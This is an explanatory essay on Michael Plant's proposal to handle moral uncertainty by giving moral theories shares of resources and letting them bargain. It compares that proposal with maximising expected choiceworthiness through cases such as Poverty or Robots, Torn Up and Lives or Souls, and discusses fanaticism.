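# Michael Plant on moral uncertainty and dividing resources between causes

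## Choosing causes when unsure which moral theory is right

Moral uncertainty is being unsure what one ought to do because one is unsure which moral theory is true. Unlike uncertainty about facts, it can remain even when a donor knows what a charity will achieve with her £1,000. She may still not know whether to give it, because she cannot decide how much the welfare of chickens, or of people born in a thousand years, should count. The philosopher Michael Plant argues that people in this position should divide their resources between the theories they find plausible. Plant works at Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre and founded the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to improve people's wellbeing cost-effectively.

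The question matters a good deal to effective altruists, who try to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them. Their main causes are global poverty, factory farming and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). Which of these they should put first depends heavily on moral theory, and the sums involved are large. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives the example of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars and whose foundation spreads its grants across causes that appeal to different moral outlooks.

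The debate uses two technical terms. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim or theory, from 0 to 100%. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours an option, which MacAskill and Ord (2018) describe in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* as the strength of the reasons for choosing it.

The moral disagreement that matters most for the choice between poverty and existential risk is about people who do not yet exist. On the total view, an outcome's value is the sum of all the wellbeing in it, so adding happy lives is good and extinction is an enormous loss. The person-affecting view values "making people happy, not making happy people", a phrase that goes back to the philosopher Jan Narveson. One version counts only people alive at the time of the choice; another counts everyone who will exist whatever one chooses. The total and person-affecting views both value saving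 a living child from malaria, but they disagree about whether it is bad if future generations never exist.

### Following the likeliest theory

The simplest rule for someone unsure which moral theory is right is My Favourite Theory, which is to follow the theory you have the most credence in. Edward Gracely proposed it in 1996, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a more careful version in 2014. It has two faults that most writers on the subject regard as serious.

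My Favourite Theory doesn't account for stakes. Suppose someone has 51% credence in a theory on which option A is slightly better than B, and 49% in a theory on which A is gravely wrong. Under My Favourite Theory, they should choose A. This seems morally reckless to MacAskill and Ord, because choosing B would be only slightly worse according to the first theory and would avoid a near-even chance of doing something terrible.

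The verdict of My Favourite Theory can also change when a theory is split into versions. In an example from the same paper, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 40% in a theory that forbids it, so under My Favourite Theory she should kill. Then she learns that there are two slightly different versions of her utilitarianism, and gives each 30%. The theory that forbids killing now has her highest credence, so she should refrain, even though she has learned nothing about whether killing one person to save ten is right.

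Gustafsson and Torpman tried to fix this by counting two versions as a single theory only if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. But almost any real person's credence will then be divided into very small shares. MacAskill and Ord imagine Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse off count for more. She must follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions of prioritarianism condemn the act. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible avoids this splitting problem but, like the first rule, ignores how much is at stake.

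### Weighing theories by their stakes

The leading alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. For each option, take its choiceworthiness on each theory, multiply by one's credence in that theory, and add up the results. With two theories:

expected choiceworthiness of A = (credence in theory 1 × A's choiceworthiness on theory 1) + (credence in theory 2 × A's choiceworthiness on theory 2)

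The appropriate option is the one with the highest total. Its fullest defence is the book by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), *Moral Uncertainty*.

Plant uses a case called Meat or Salad to show the appeal of MEC. A diner who would enjoy the meat more has 40% credence in a view on which eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% in a view on which both dishes are permissible. Under My Favourite Theory, she may eat the meat. Under MEC, she should choose the salad. Suppose, for illustration, that the salad is worth 0 on both views, while the meat is worth −100 on the first and +1 on the second, for the pleasure. The meat's expected choiceworthiness is then 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 1 = −39.4, which is lower than the salad's 0. Most people, including Plant, share the intuition that she should order the salad.

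MEC can also pick an option that no theory ranks first. MacAskill and Ord describe a doctor, Susan, with one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. Giving it all to the human yields 50 units of welfare, giving it all to the chimpanzee yields 100, and splitting it yields 49 for each. Susan thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to count fully or not at all. Her expected total is therefore 50 for treating either patient alone and 73.5 for splitting. Splitting seems the sensible choice, even though she is certain that it is slightly wrong.

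The main positive argument for the rule is an analogy with factual uncertainty, since good verdicts in a few cases would not be enough to establish it. The standard theory for factual uncertainty is to maximise expected utility, which means weighting how good each outcome would be by how probable it is. People reason this way about whether to carry an umbrella or insure a house. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord see no reason why moral uncertainty should need a different rule, since we can use the same method whether we are unsure about biology or about what is necessary and what is contingent.

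The book argues that it makes sense to speak of the chance that utilitarianism is true, even if all moral truths are necessary truths. It gives the example of a bet on the thousandth decimal digit of π. Whether that digit is a 7 is also a matter of necessity, but someone who has not worked it out should give it a credence of 10% and should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is a 7.

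A further argument seems to me harder to rebut. Suppose a diner is certain that she must not eat a person, in the moral sense of the word, but unsure whether a chicken is one. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience (a question of fact) or about which experiences make something a person (a question of morals). If the two kinds of doubt call for different rules, she may need to work hard to classify her doubt before she can decide what to eat, which is absurd. This argument supports only using the same rule for both kinds of doubt, and does not depend on that rule being expected utility. MacAskill and Ord accept that if some other theory, such as one that gives extra weight to risk, proves correct for uncertainty about facts, it should govern moral uncertainty as well.

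### Putting two theories on one scale

The sums above assume that a unit of choiceworthiness means the same thing on both theories. Putting the stakes of two moral theories on one scale is called intertheoretic comparison. Several philosophers, including James Hudson, Gracely and John Broome, have denied that this is possible.

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show why the doubt arises. Suppose one population has 4 people with an average wellbeing of 50, and another has 16 people with an average of 25. On the total view, the second is better, by 400 to 200. On the average view, which counts only average wellbeing, the first is better, by 50 to 25. With equal credence in each view, the naive sum favours the larger population, because a gain of 200 outweighs a loss of 25. But neither theory determines which numbers to use. The average view fixes only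 the order of outcomes and the ratios between differences in value, so its numbers could just as well be 50 million and 25 million, in which case the sum favours the smaller population.

Defenders of MEC reply that some comparisons between theories are obvious, so the claim that theories can never be compared must be wrong. MacAskill and Ord give the example of a utilitarianism that counts everyone's wellbeing except Richard Nixon's. It clearly agrees with ordinary utilitarianism about how much everyone else matters. They concede that the average and total views may have no common scale, and claim only that MEC is right where a scale exists. For the remaining cases, *Moral Uncertainty* uses methods from voting theory.

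This is a fair defence, but it leaves MEC's leading example less secure than it first appears. Suppose that on ordinary morality a unit of human welfare is worth 10,000 and a unit of animal welfare is worth 1. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that a theory could make them equal either by raising animal welfare to 10,000 or by lowering human welfare to 1. Eating meat is a grave wrong on the first theory, but on the second it is exactly as bad as it is on ordinary morality, and the pleasure of the meal may outweigh that. They think a reasonable person could hold either theory, so the argument for choosing the salad requires some credence in the first.

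The total and person-affecting views are much easier to compare. Both can place the same value on improving the life of somebody alive today, and they differ only over who else counts. *Moral Uncertainty* treats this pair as a case where the comparison is intuitively obvious. The difficulty of comparing value across theories therefore gives little support to a critic who thinks MEC goes wrong in choosing between poverty and existential risk.

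### Poverty or Robots

In Plant's central case, Poverty or Robots, someone has 60% credence in the total view and 40% in the person-affecting view. On the total view, the top priority is preventing existential risks, such as those from unsafe artificial intelligence, and giving to the poor is good but hundreds of times less cost-effective. On the person-affecting view, the priority is helping people in global poverty.

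To see what MEC implies, suppose for illustration that, on a common scale, a pound spent on poverty is worth 1 on both views, and a pound spent on existential risk is worth 300 on the total view and 0 on the person-affecting view.

| Use of one pound | Total view | Person-affecting view | Expected value at 60% credence in the total view | Expected value at 1% credence in the total view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
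| Poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Existential risk | 300 | 0 | 180 | 3 |

If *p* is the credence in the total view, a pound for existential risk has an expected value of 300*p*, and a pound for poverty has an expected value of 1 whatever *p* is. Existential risk therefore has the higher expected value whenever *p* is above 1/300, or about 0.33%. If each further pound does as much good as the last, moving any pound from poverty to existential risk then raises the total, so the whole budget should move. At 60% credence in the total view, an even split has an expected value of 90.5 per pound, compared with 180 for giving everything to existential risk. Even a donor who was 99% confident in the person-affecting view would have to give nothing to poverty.

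My Favourite Theory doesn't divide the money either. At 60% credence in the total view, all of it goes to existential risk, and if that credence fell to 49%, all of it would go to poverty.

The calculation rests on a general argument by Greaves and Ord. They prove that, for a wide range of theories about the value of populations, the option with the highest expected value becomes the one that is best on the total view as the number of possible future people grows. This holds however low one's credence in the total view is, provided it isn't zero, because the stakes on that view grow with the size of the future while the stakes on rival theories stay bounded. Strictly, the theory that determines the choice may be a close relative of the total view, on which a new life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold.

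They also ask whether the real future is large enough for this to matter. Suppose humanity can expect another million years, with 7 billion new people each century, and that the present generation could cut the probability of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime wellbeing. The expected gain is a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 10,000 future generations, or a tenth of one generation's wellbeing, and the sacrifice is a thousandth. The net gain on the total view is therefore 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view, so a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough to favour the sacrifice. The inputs are open to dispute, and the result depends on the natural common scale described above. The total view may not prevail on some other scales, which try to give each theory equal influence. Still, a 1% credence in a view that many specialists hold is not unusual.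 Whether much smaller credences should be able to decide the matter is a separate dispute.

### Why a large funder splits its money anyway

The biggest funder in effective altruism did not follow MEC to this conclusion. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which distributes Moskovitz and Tuna's money. His *Worldview Diversification* (2016) explains its policy of "putting significant resources behind each worldview that we find highly plausible". A worldview in this sense is broader than a moral theory, because it also includes contested beliefs about facts and about how to handle uncertainty.

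Karnofsky began with the case against splitting money between causes. By his estimates, malaria charity bought a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns to free hens from cages bought the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. If a hen's year matters as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If it matters a hundredth as much, they still do 100 times as much, and if it doesn't matter at all, they do no good. The two causes would do roughly equal good per dollar only by coincidence. A funder that cares about expected good, and doesn't mind the risk of achieving nothing, therefore seems bound to fund only one.

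Karnofsky's main answer was that returns diminish. He guessed that in some fields, ten times the money would accomplish only twice as much. Suppose a funder is choosing among ten worldviews, one of them five times as good a bet as each of the others. If it splits its budget equally, the best worldview yields 5 units and the other nine yield 1 each, for a total of 14. If it puts the whole budget behind the best one, ten times the money yields only twice as much, or 10 units. Karnofsky added that a funder with staff in many fields can change course if its views change, and can advise donors with different views. He did not think the policy made sense for an individual giving $100, or even $100,000, a year.

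The argument from diminishing returns is sound within its scope, which Karnofsky himself limited to worldviews of roughly similar expected value. He accepted that when one worldview's expected value is orders of magnitude higher, the gap probably outweighs the diminishing returns. The gap is that large in Poverty or Robots. At 60% credence, the value of the marginal pound spent on existential risk would have to fall 180-fold before the next pound did more good if spent on the poor.

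Plant distinguishes two reasons to diversify. A donor who is certain of one moral theory may still diversify because returns diminish. For example, a convinced believer in the total view might fund AI safety research until the best projects have their money, then turn to poverty. A donor who doubts her theory may instead want some of her money to go to a cause favoured under a rival theory, even if the first cause could still use all of it. Plant thinks that most people mean this second kind of diversification when they appeal to worldview diversification, and that only this kind lacked a justification.

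Karnofsky did sketch one. He asked what people with different values would agree to if they negotiated before knowing which of them would become rich, and suggested they would have whoever did put some money into everyone's most important causes. But he offered this as a rough outline, it again relied on diminishing returns, and it did not settle how much each cause should get. Kaczmarek and colleagues call the foundation's rationale "somewhat imprecise", and hold that no existing account of moral uncertainty supported splitting donations in proportion to one's credences. In his attempt to supply such an account, Plant keeps the idea of a negotiation but makes the parties the moral theories within a single person's mind.

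## Plant's proposal to divide resources and let moral theories bargain

Plant proposes treating someone who is morally uncertain as if she were several people, each convinced of a different moral theory. Each owns a share of her money and time equal to her credence in that theory, and can spend it alone or make deals with the others. She should do whatever they would jointly end up doing.

### Where the idea came from

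Economists use bargaining theory to work out which deal people will strike when several deals would leave them all better off. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) was the first detailed attempt to apply it to moral uncertainty. In its model, the bargainers are moral theories, and a theory's bargaining power increases with one's credence in it.

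Any such model needs a disagreement point, which is what happens if the bargaining theories reach no deal. It matters because a bargainer who would do well without a deal can hold out for more. In a pay dispute, the disagreement point is a real event, such as a strike. Moral theories don't literally negotiate, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt proposed choosing whichever disagreement point leads to sensible verdicts. Their candidates included drawing lots to decide which theory gets its way, the worst available result for each theory, and doing nothing. At first they tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC, but in the paper published in 2024 they left open which was better.

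Plant was more enthusiastic. In an informal sketch, *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), he called the approach internal bargaining and relied on everyday experience instead of mathematics. Two friends who want different food may take turns, settle on a third restaurant or eat separately, and he thought the parts of a divided mind could do much the same. Credence also has a different role in his version, determining how much of the person's money and time each theory receives rather than how much bargaining power it has.

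Harry Lloyd, a summer research fellow at Plant's institute that year, arrived at a similar view before he had read Plant's sketch. His paper *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* models moral theories as property owners in a free market. Lloyd also showed that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's approach does not reliably lead to proportional division, in which someone with x% credence in a theory uses x% of their resources as it recommends. Suppose a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations, and the disagreement point is a lottery for her whole budget. If the health theory is averse to risk, its representative will give up some money to avoid the chance of getting nothing, and in Lloyd's example health gets only half the budget. Lloyd saw no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should cost it money.

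In their 2025 paper, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant combine Lloyd's property rights with the bargaining formula that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had used, and call the result moral marketplace theory.

### When the theories agree, conflict or have unrelated priorities

In his sketch, Plant sorts choices by how the theories' priorities are related. If every theory favours the same charity, there is nothing to negotiate and that charity gets all the money.

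If the theories' priorities conflict, their representatives may do better by trading. In a case Plant calls More or Fewer, a donor is evenly divided between a theory that prioritizes saving lives and one that holds that the Earth is overpopulated and prioritizes reducing the population. If each representative spent its own half of the money, their efforts would largely cancel out. Both think relieving poverty is nearly as good as their own top choice, so they agree to fund that.

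If the representatives' priorities are unrelated, neither has anything to offer the other, and each spends its own share. Plant treats Poverty or Robots as a case of this kind, so the donor with 60% credence in the total view gives 60% of her money to reducing existential risk and 40% to the poor.

A commenter on Plant's post pointed out that even unrelated priorities conflict in one sense, since a pound spent on one cause is no longer available for the other. Plant agreed that the distinction needed tightening. The 2025 paper's sharper test is whether some other use of the money would be better for both representatives than each spending its own share. In Poverty or Robots there is no such use, because moving a pound towards poverty makes things worse on the total view and moving it the other way makes things worse on the person-affecting view.

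### How the marketplace works

Kaczmarek and colleagues set out a procedure that amounts to four steps:

1. Give each moral theory a representative, who ranks outcomes exactly as the theory does.
2. Give each representative a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in the theory.
3. Work out what the representatives would do if each spent its share alone. This is the disagreement point, and where the resource is money it is simply proportional division.
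4. Look for a deal that every representative prefers to the disagreement point. If there is none, the proportional division stands.

Often there are many such deals. To choose among them, the authors use the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. For two theories, it is the deal that maximises this product:

(theory 1's score for the deal − its score for the disagreement point) × (theory 2's score for the deal − its score for the disagreement point)

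Nash showed in 1950 that only this rule meets four conditions. Changing the units in which one bargainer measures value must not change the deal. No other available deal may make one bargainer better off without making another worse off. Bargainers in identical positions must do equally well. Removing an option the bargainers would not have chosen must not change the deal.

Suppose one deal gives each of two representatives a gain of 4, while another gives them gains of 2 and 6. The products of the gains are 16 and 12, so they choose the first deal. Moving to the second deal would halve one gain and raise the other by only half, whatever units each theory uses. The marketplace therefore needs no common scale for comparing the theories' gains, and a representative can't obtain more by insisting that the stakes are enormous.

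This approach works only with theories that measure how much better one option is than another, which excludes theories that only sort acts into permitted and forbidden. Kaczmarek and colleagues adopt this restriction for simplicity. Lloyd's earlier version avoided it by using a rule based on rankings alone. The rule considers only deals that no theory ranks below the disagreement point and that can't be improved for one theory without being made worse for another. For each representative, it scores each of these deals by the fraction of them that the representative likes no better than that deal. It then picks the deal whose lowest score is highest.

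### Two donors

In Torn Up, Jane wants to give away her fortune. One moral theory tells her to fund deworming pills for children in distant countries, and another tells her to fund local soup kitchens. Suppose she has 60% credence in the first theory, on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in the second, on which the reverse is true. If she gives *d*% to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, then:

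- on the deworming theory, her giving is worth 5*d* + (100 − *d*) = 100 + 4*d*
- on the soup kitchen theory, it is worth *d* + 5 × (100 − *d*) = 500 − 4*d*
- the expected choiceworthiness is 0.6 × (100 + 4*d*) + 0.4 × (500 − 4*d*) = 260 + 0.8*d*

The total rises with every extra percentage point for deworming, so under MEC Jane should give deworming everything, for a score of 340. In the marketplace, the deworming representative owns 60% of the money and the other owns 40%. Neither can gain unless the other loses, so they make no deal and Jane splits her fortune 60/40. That scores only 308 by MEC's measure, and a defender of MEC will say that splitting loses 32 points.

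The representatives do make a deal in the case of procreation. Jane is now evenly divided between total utilitarianism, which accepts the total view, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is gravely wrong. She can divide her money among a fertility programme, a contraception programme and malaria nets. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions that go to each, her giving scores 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* on total utilitarianism and −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m* on anti-natalism.

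If each representative spends its half on its favourite programme, the effects cancel out and the result scores 0 under both theories. If both fund nets, the result scores 3 under both. But neither will fund nets without a contract, because whatever the other does, a representative adds 5 to its own score by spending its half on its favourite programme and only 1.5 by spending it on nets. With a contract, they put everything into nets, which gives the highest available Nash product, 3 × 3 = 9.

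This result depends on Jane being almost evenly divided. If she had 80% credence in total utilitarianism, the same formula would put about 56% of her money into fertility, 44% into nets and nothing into contraception. The formula also gives reason to doubt a remark in Plant's sketch. He suggested that a theory with £1,000 might refuse to deal with an opposing theory that had £1, and let the smaller theory undo a little of its work. But if a pound on one side cancels a pound on the other, each could move £1 to the compromise and both would gain.

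Sometimes one representative doesn't mind what happens. George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car and could give the money to a malaria charity instead. He mostly believes a common-sense morality that permits either choice, but has some credence in Peter Singer's view that he must give. Giving is certainly permissible, but keeping the money might be gravely wrong, so MEC seems to require him to give all of it, however little credence he has in Singer's view. Kaczmarek and colleagues say he may either give it all or give only the share that belongs to Singer's view. This seems an advantage, because morality then demands more of George the more confident he is that it is demanding.

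### Should credence determine the shares?

The same commenter on Plant's post had a more basic worry that Plant assumes each theory should get resources in proportion to credence, when a good account of moral uncertainty ought to derive the division. The commenter preferred Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's approach, where credence determines bargaining power and the shares are calculated from that.

Plant replied that if someone has 80% credence in a theory, it is natural to say that the theory should get 80% of their resources, but much less natural to say that it should get 80% of the bargaining power. He accepted that the best form of the view was an open question. The 2025 paper adds that people in a market begin with rights over what they own, so each theory should begin with its fair share.

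The commenter is right that this is an assumption, and the comparison with markets doesn't justify it. A market needs some initial distribution of property, but we can't work out what that distribution should be from how markets work. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face the same problem, though, since they also assume that bargaining power should match credence. The case for proportional shares therefore depends mostly on the intuition that Jane should split her money in Torn Up.

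It is hard to say how far to trust that intuition. Lloyd mentions evidence that people divide things up out of habit. Investors whose provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered the reverse put four-fifths into stocks. He replies that his intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection much better than any intuition he has for splitting investments. That is some evidence for trusting it, but it will not persuade anyone whose own intuition fades on reflection.

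Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also doubt that people who want to split a budget 60/40 would be just as happy with a weighted coin toss that gives one cause a 60% chance of the whole budget and the other a 40% chance. Yet their approach ranks the two options equally if every pound has equal value according to each theory. The doubt applies to Plant's view too, because although the marketplace makes splitting the default, its representatives would have no reason to object to the coin toss. Lloyd isn't sure that the coin toss is so implausible.

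### Choices that cannot be divided

Many moral choices don't involve dividing anything. In Mining Safari, 10 giraffes are trapped in Shaft A of a flooding mine and 20 canaries in Shaft B. You can block one shaft fully, which saves the animals in it and drowns the others. If you partly block both, all the animals die, and if you block neither, some survive in each. You are evenly split between Singer's view that a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's and a view, based on philosopher Shelly Kagan's work, that it counts a quarter as much.

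Dividing the bricks in proportion to your credences would kill every animal. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead hold a lottery to choose which representative decides, and each one's chance of winning equals your credence in its theory. Before the draw, the representatives can agree on what the winner will do.

| Option | Score on Singer's view | Score on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block Shaft A | 10 | 10 |
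| Block Shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |
| Lottery with no deal | 15 | 7.5 |

Without a deal, Singer's representative would block Shaft B and Kagan's would block Shaft A, so each faces an even chance of the best and second-worst result in its column. Blocking neither shaft gives both a higher score than that, and it is also the Nash solution, so they agree on it whoever wins. (The scores of 16 and 8 seem to be a slip. The paper has 6 giraffes and 12 canaries surviving, which would make them 18 and 9 and the deal better still.)

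The lottery is harder to accept when no deal is possible. In the Trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push George, who is wearing a heavy backpack, into its path. You have 10% credence in a theory on which you should push him and 90% in a theory on which that would violate his rights. The representatives have nothing to trade, so the lottery gives a 10% chance that you should kill George. One author finds randomising plausible here, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

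They therefore offer a second version of the theory. The representatives still bargain as if the lottery will take place, but if their deals leave anything to chance, you do whichever option is most likely to win. In Trolley, you leave George alone. In Mining Safari, nothing changes, since the representatives have already agreed. The paper leaves open which version is better.

The second version is easier to accept, but when there are only two options and nothing to trade, it ignores the stakes just as My Favourite Theory does. Plant noticed a similar problem in 2022, when he discussed the diner choosing between meat and salad. He rejected a lottery because it ignores how much the choice matters according to each theory. He also considered letting the representatives of the theory with more credence overrule the others, but thought they would usually hold back because they might need the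 others' cooperation later. He favoured a bargain in which the diner orders the salad and the representatives of the theory that would have allowed the meat get something in return on another occasion, such as more charity work. This works only if the representatives can bargain over several choices at once.

### Bargaining over one choice or several

It is hard to decide how many choices the theories should bargain over at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds and illustrate it with a case called Two Binary Choices. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to reducing extinction risk or to supporting homeless people. She splits her credence evenly between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The four combinations score as follows under each theory:

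| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction risk reduction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk reduction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

Total utilitarianism gives the donation far more weight than the killing, and common-sense morality does the reverse. If the representatives bargain over both choices together, each concedes the choice that matters less to its theory. Jenny then lets two people die and funds extinction risk reduction, which scores 9 on both theories. If they bargain over each choice separately, they have nothing to trade, so each choice becomes an even lottery and the average score is 0 on both theories. Under the second version of the marketplace, every tied option is permissible, so Jenny could kill one person and support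 the homeless, which scores −9 on both theories.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious defect. In principle Jenny should consider every choice she will ever face, but nobody can do that, and any narrower grouping seems arbitrary. They point out that MEC avoids this problem when the choices are separate moral questions under each theory, because the best option in each choice is then part of the best combination.

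Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the grouping need not be arbitrary. A theory of moral uncertainty is meant to help someone decide what to do, so her options should be the plans she can decide on now. Hardly anyone can settle on a complete plan for the rest of her life, but almost anyone could choose among Jenny's four combinations, so the representatives should bargain over both choices together. Kaczmarek and colleagues add that the version of MEC designed for theories without a common scale has its own small-worlds problem.

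This is a good answer for Jenny, who faces both choices at once, but it is less convincing when the choices are months apart. Two people with the same credences, facing the same choices, could get different verdicts because one is better at planning, and it is odd for planning skill to affect whether killing someone is permissible.

Lloyd's earlier paper has a more ambitious solution, in which the representatives make contracts about future choices. In one of his examples, the representatives of two theories with equal credence face two spending decisions, and each cares more about a different one. If they divide the money evenly both times, each scores the result at 750. If each lets the other control the decision the other cares more about, both score it at 1,100.

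Such contracts could leave someone bound by opinions she has since given up. Lloyd therefore asks what the representatives would have agreed to if she had always had her present credences and evidence. To apply this, the person would have to reconstruct every moral choice she has faced so far, and the deals her theories' representatives would have made about future choices. Lloyd accepts that people may need a rough rule of thumb instead, and leaves finding one to later work.

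## Whether small chances of enormous value should decide

Plant mainly objects that MEC can make someone act on a moral theory she is almost sure is false. This is a form of fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of enormous value outweigh a modest good that is certain.

His example is Lives or Souls. A donor is about to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, and her gift would save one child's life. Then she sees evidence that the Against Hell Foundation reliably converts people to a religion that says converts are saved from eternal damnation. She thinks the religion is almost certainly false, but it teaches that a soul is worth vastly more than a life. Suppose she gives it a one in a million chance of being true, and a soul is worth a billion lives if it is. A conversion then has an expected value of 1,000 lives, so under MEC she should give to the Against Hell Foundation.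 Plant thinks this is clearly the wrong answer.

The same thing happens with how much to give. In Partial Singerian, someone has 10% credence in Singer's view that people in rich countries must give away a large part of what they have, and 90% in common-sense views on which such giving is admirable but optional. The stakes are so high on Singer's view that, under MEC, she should follow it anyway. Plant objects that this lets a view she thinks unlikely override the others just because it places more at stake. If the views bargain instead, the representative of Singer's view gives away its whole tenth of her resources and the common-sense representative gives a little of its share, so she gives slightly more than 10%.

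George, who must choose between malaria nets and his dream car, faces the same pressure under MEC. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest relieving it by counting George's own interests as a reason for keeping some of the money. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite the philosopher Leora Sung's objection that this replaces one demand with another, because beyond a certain point George would be forbidden to make the sacrifice.

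The demandingness cases are weaker evidence against MEC than Lives or Souls, because 10% is not a tiny credence. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that she is wrongly letting children die might well conclude that she should give more than a tenth. Plant endorses the same kind of reasoning when it leads the diner to order the salad.

### Why a small credence has little influence

Under Plant's proposal, a donor with £10,000 and a one-in-a-million credence in the religion would give its representative one penny. The representative could spend the penny on conversions, but would get no more even if a soul were worth a trillion lives. Where a choice can't be divided, Plant expected the representatives of better-supported theories to overrule such an improbable one, so he suggested calling his approach anti-fanatical.

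The Nash formula for choosing among deals doesn't reward high stakes either. In the procreation case, Jane is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, and *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues multiply all of anti-natalism's scores by ten. The product to maximise becomes:

(10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*) × (−100*f* + 100*c* + 30*m*) = 10 × (10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*) × (−10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*)

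(The paper misprints the final 3*m* as 30*m*.) The right-hand side is ten times the original product, so the same division maximises it, and Jane still gives everything to nets. Under MEC, the change would move all her money from nets to contraception. Nets originally had the highest expected score, 3 against 0 for either of the other programmes, but with the larger numbers nets score 16.5 and contraception scores 45.

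Low credence limits a theory's influence even when a deal is possible. If Jane had only 1% credence in anti-natalism, the formula would put about 97.8% of her money into fertility and 2.2% into nets. Multiplying anti-natalism's scores by a number, however large, would not change this split.

Raising the stakes of one choice relative to others within the same theory can change the deal. With even credences again, the formula gives about 10% to contraception and 90% to nets if, on anti-natalism, the fertility and contraception programmes matter ten times as much as before and nets are still worth 3. Raising the multiple further has little effect, since contraception's share never exceeds about 11.5%.

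Lloyd's theory of moral uncertainty ignores the overall scale of the stakes. He considers someone who moves her credence from one moral theory to another that is identical except that everything matters a hundred times as much. Under MEC this can change most of her decisions, but in Lloyd's market it changes nothing. He defends this result by arguing that comparisons of stakes between theories make no sense, even between two versions of utilitarianism that differ only over whether animals count. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think these two versions obviously agree about the value of saving a human life. Lloyd replies that human welfare arguably matters less in the version that includes animals, since it is no longer all that matters.

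This is a serious drawback, because the total and person-affecting views seem just as easy to compare, and anyone who thinks so has to explain why that comparison should play no part in the decision.

### Resistant but not immune

Bargaining can still lead to fanatical choices. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found their approach more robust to fanaticism than MEC, but "not completely immune from fanaticism". The commenter who had questioned Plant's proportional shares pointed this out, and also noticed that Plant's table comparing the theories wrongly gave MEC a tick for being non-fanatical.

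In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, a theory with very low credence can decide the choice because of the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the theories fail to agree. Suppose option A is one point better than B on a theory with 99% credence, and B is one point better than A on a theory with 1%. Suppose also that failing to agree would be 1,000 points worse than B on the first theory, but no worse than A on the second. Their formula selects B because the first theory's representative has so much to lose from disagreement that it concedes completely. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real cases have this structure.

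The moral marketplace is safer when the resource is money. If talks fail, a representative with 99% of the credence still controls 99% of the budget. But a representative with a small share might still be able to spend it on something terrible according to the other theories, and the other representatives would then pay a lot to prevent it.

### Doubts about morality and doubts about facts

Defenders of MEC reply that fanaticism is a problem for everyone. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain of utilitarianism but has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is never permissible. If lying is infinitely wrong on that theory, the lie's expected choiceworthiness is minus infinity, and under MEC Doug must let ten people die.

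They refuse simply to accept this verdict. Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong, so the sums for both options break down and MEC can no longer rank them. They also deny that he should have zero credence in absolutism, since serious philosophers such as Kant seem to have held it. Their main response is that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts. Nobody should be completely certain that there is no infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers, and they think that whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it for moral theories too. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) likewise treats fanaticism as something MEC inherits from expected value theory.

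Plant, who disagrees with them, summarizes their position as the view that fanaticism is a drawback we should expect to accept. The book is more cautious. It says that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory solution, but it offers two partial remedies. The first treats absolutism as only ranking acts, without measuring how much worse lying is. The second gives some credence to a different common scale, on which absolutism and utilitarianism agree about how bad a lie is, but saving lives matters infinitely more on utilitarianism. If Doug's credence in that version of utilitarianism is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism, he should lie according to MEC. These remedies are designed for infinite stakes, and are less helpful when a theory values a soul at exactly a billion lives.

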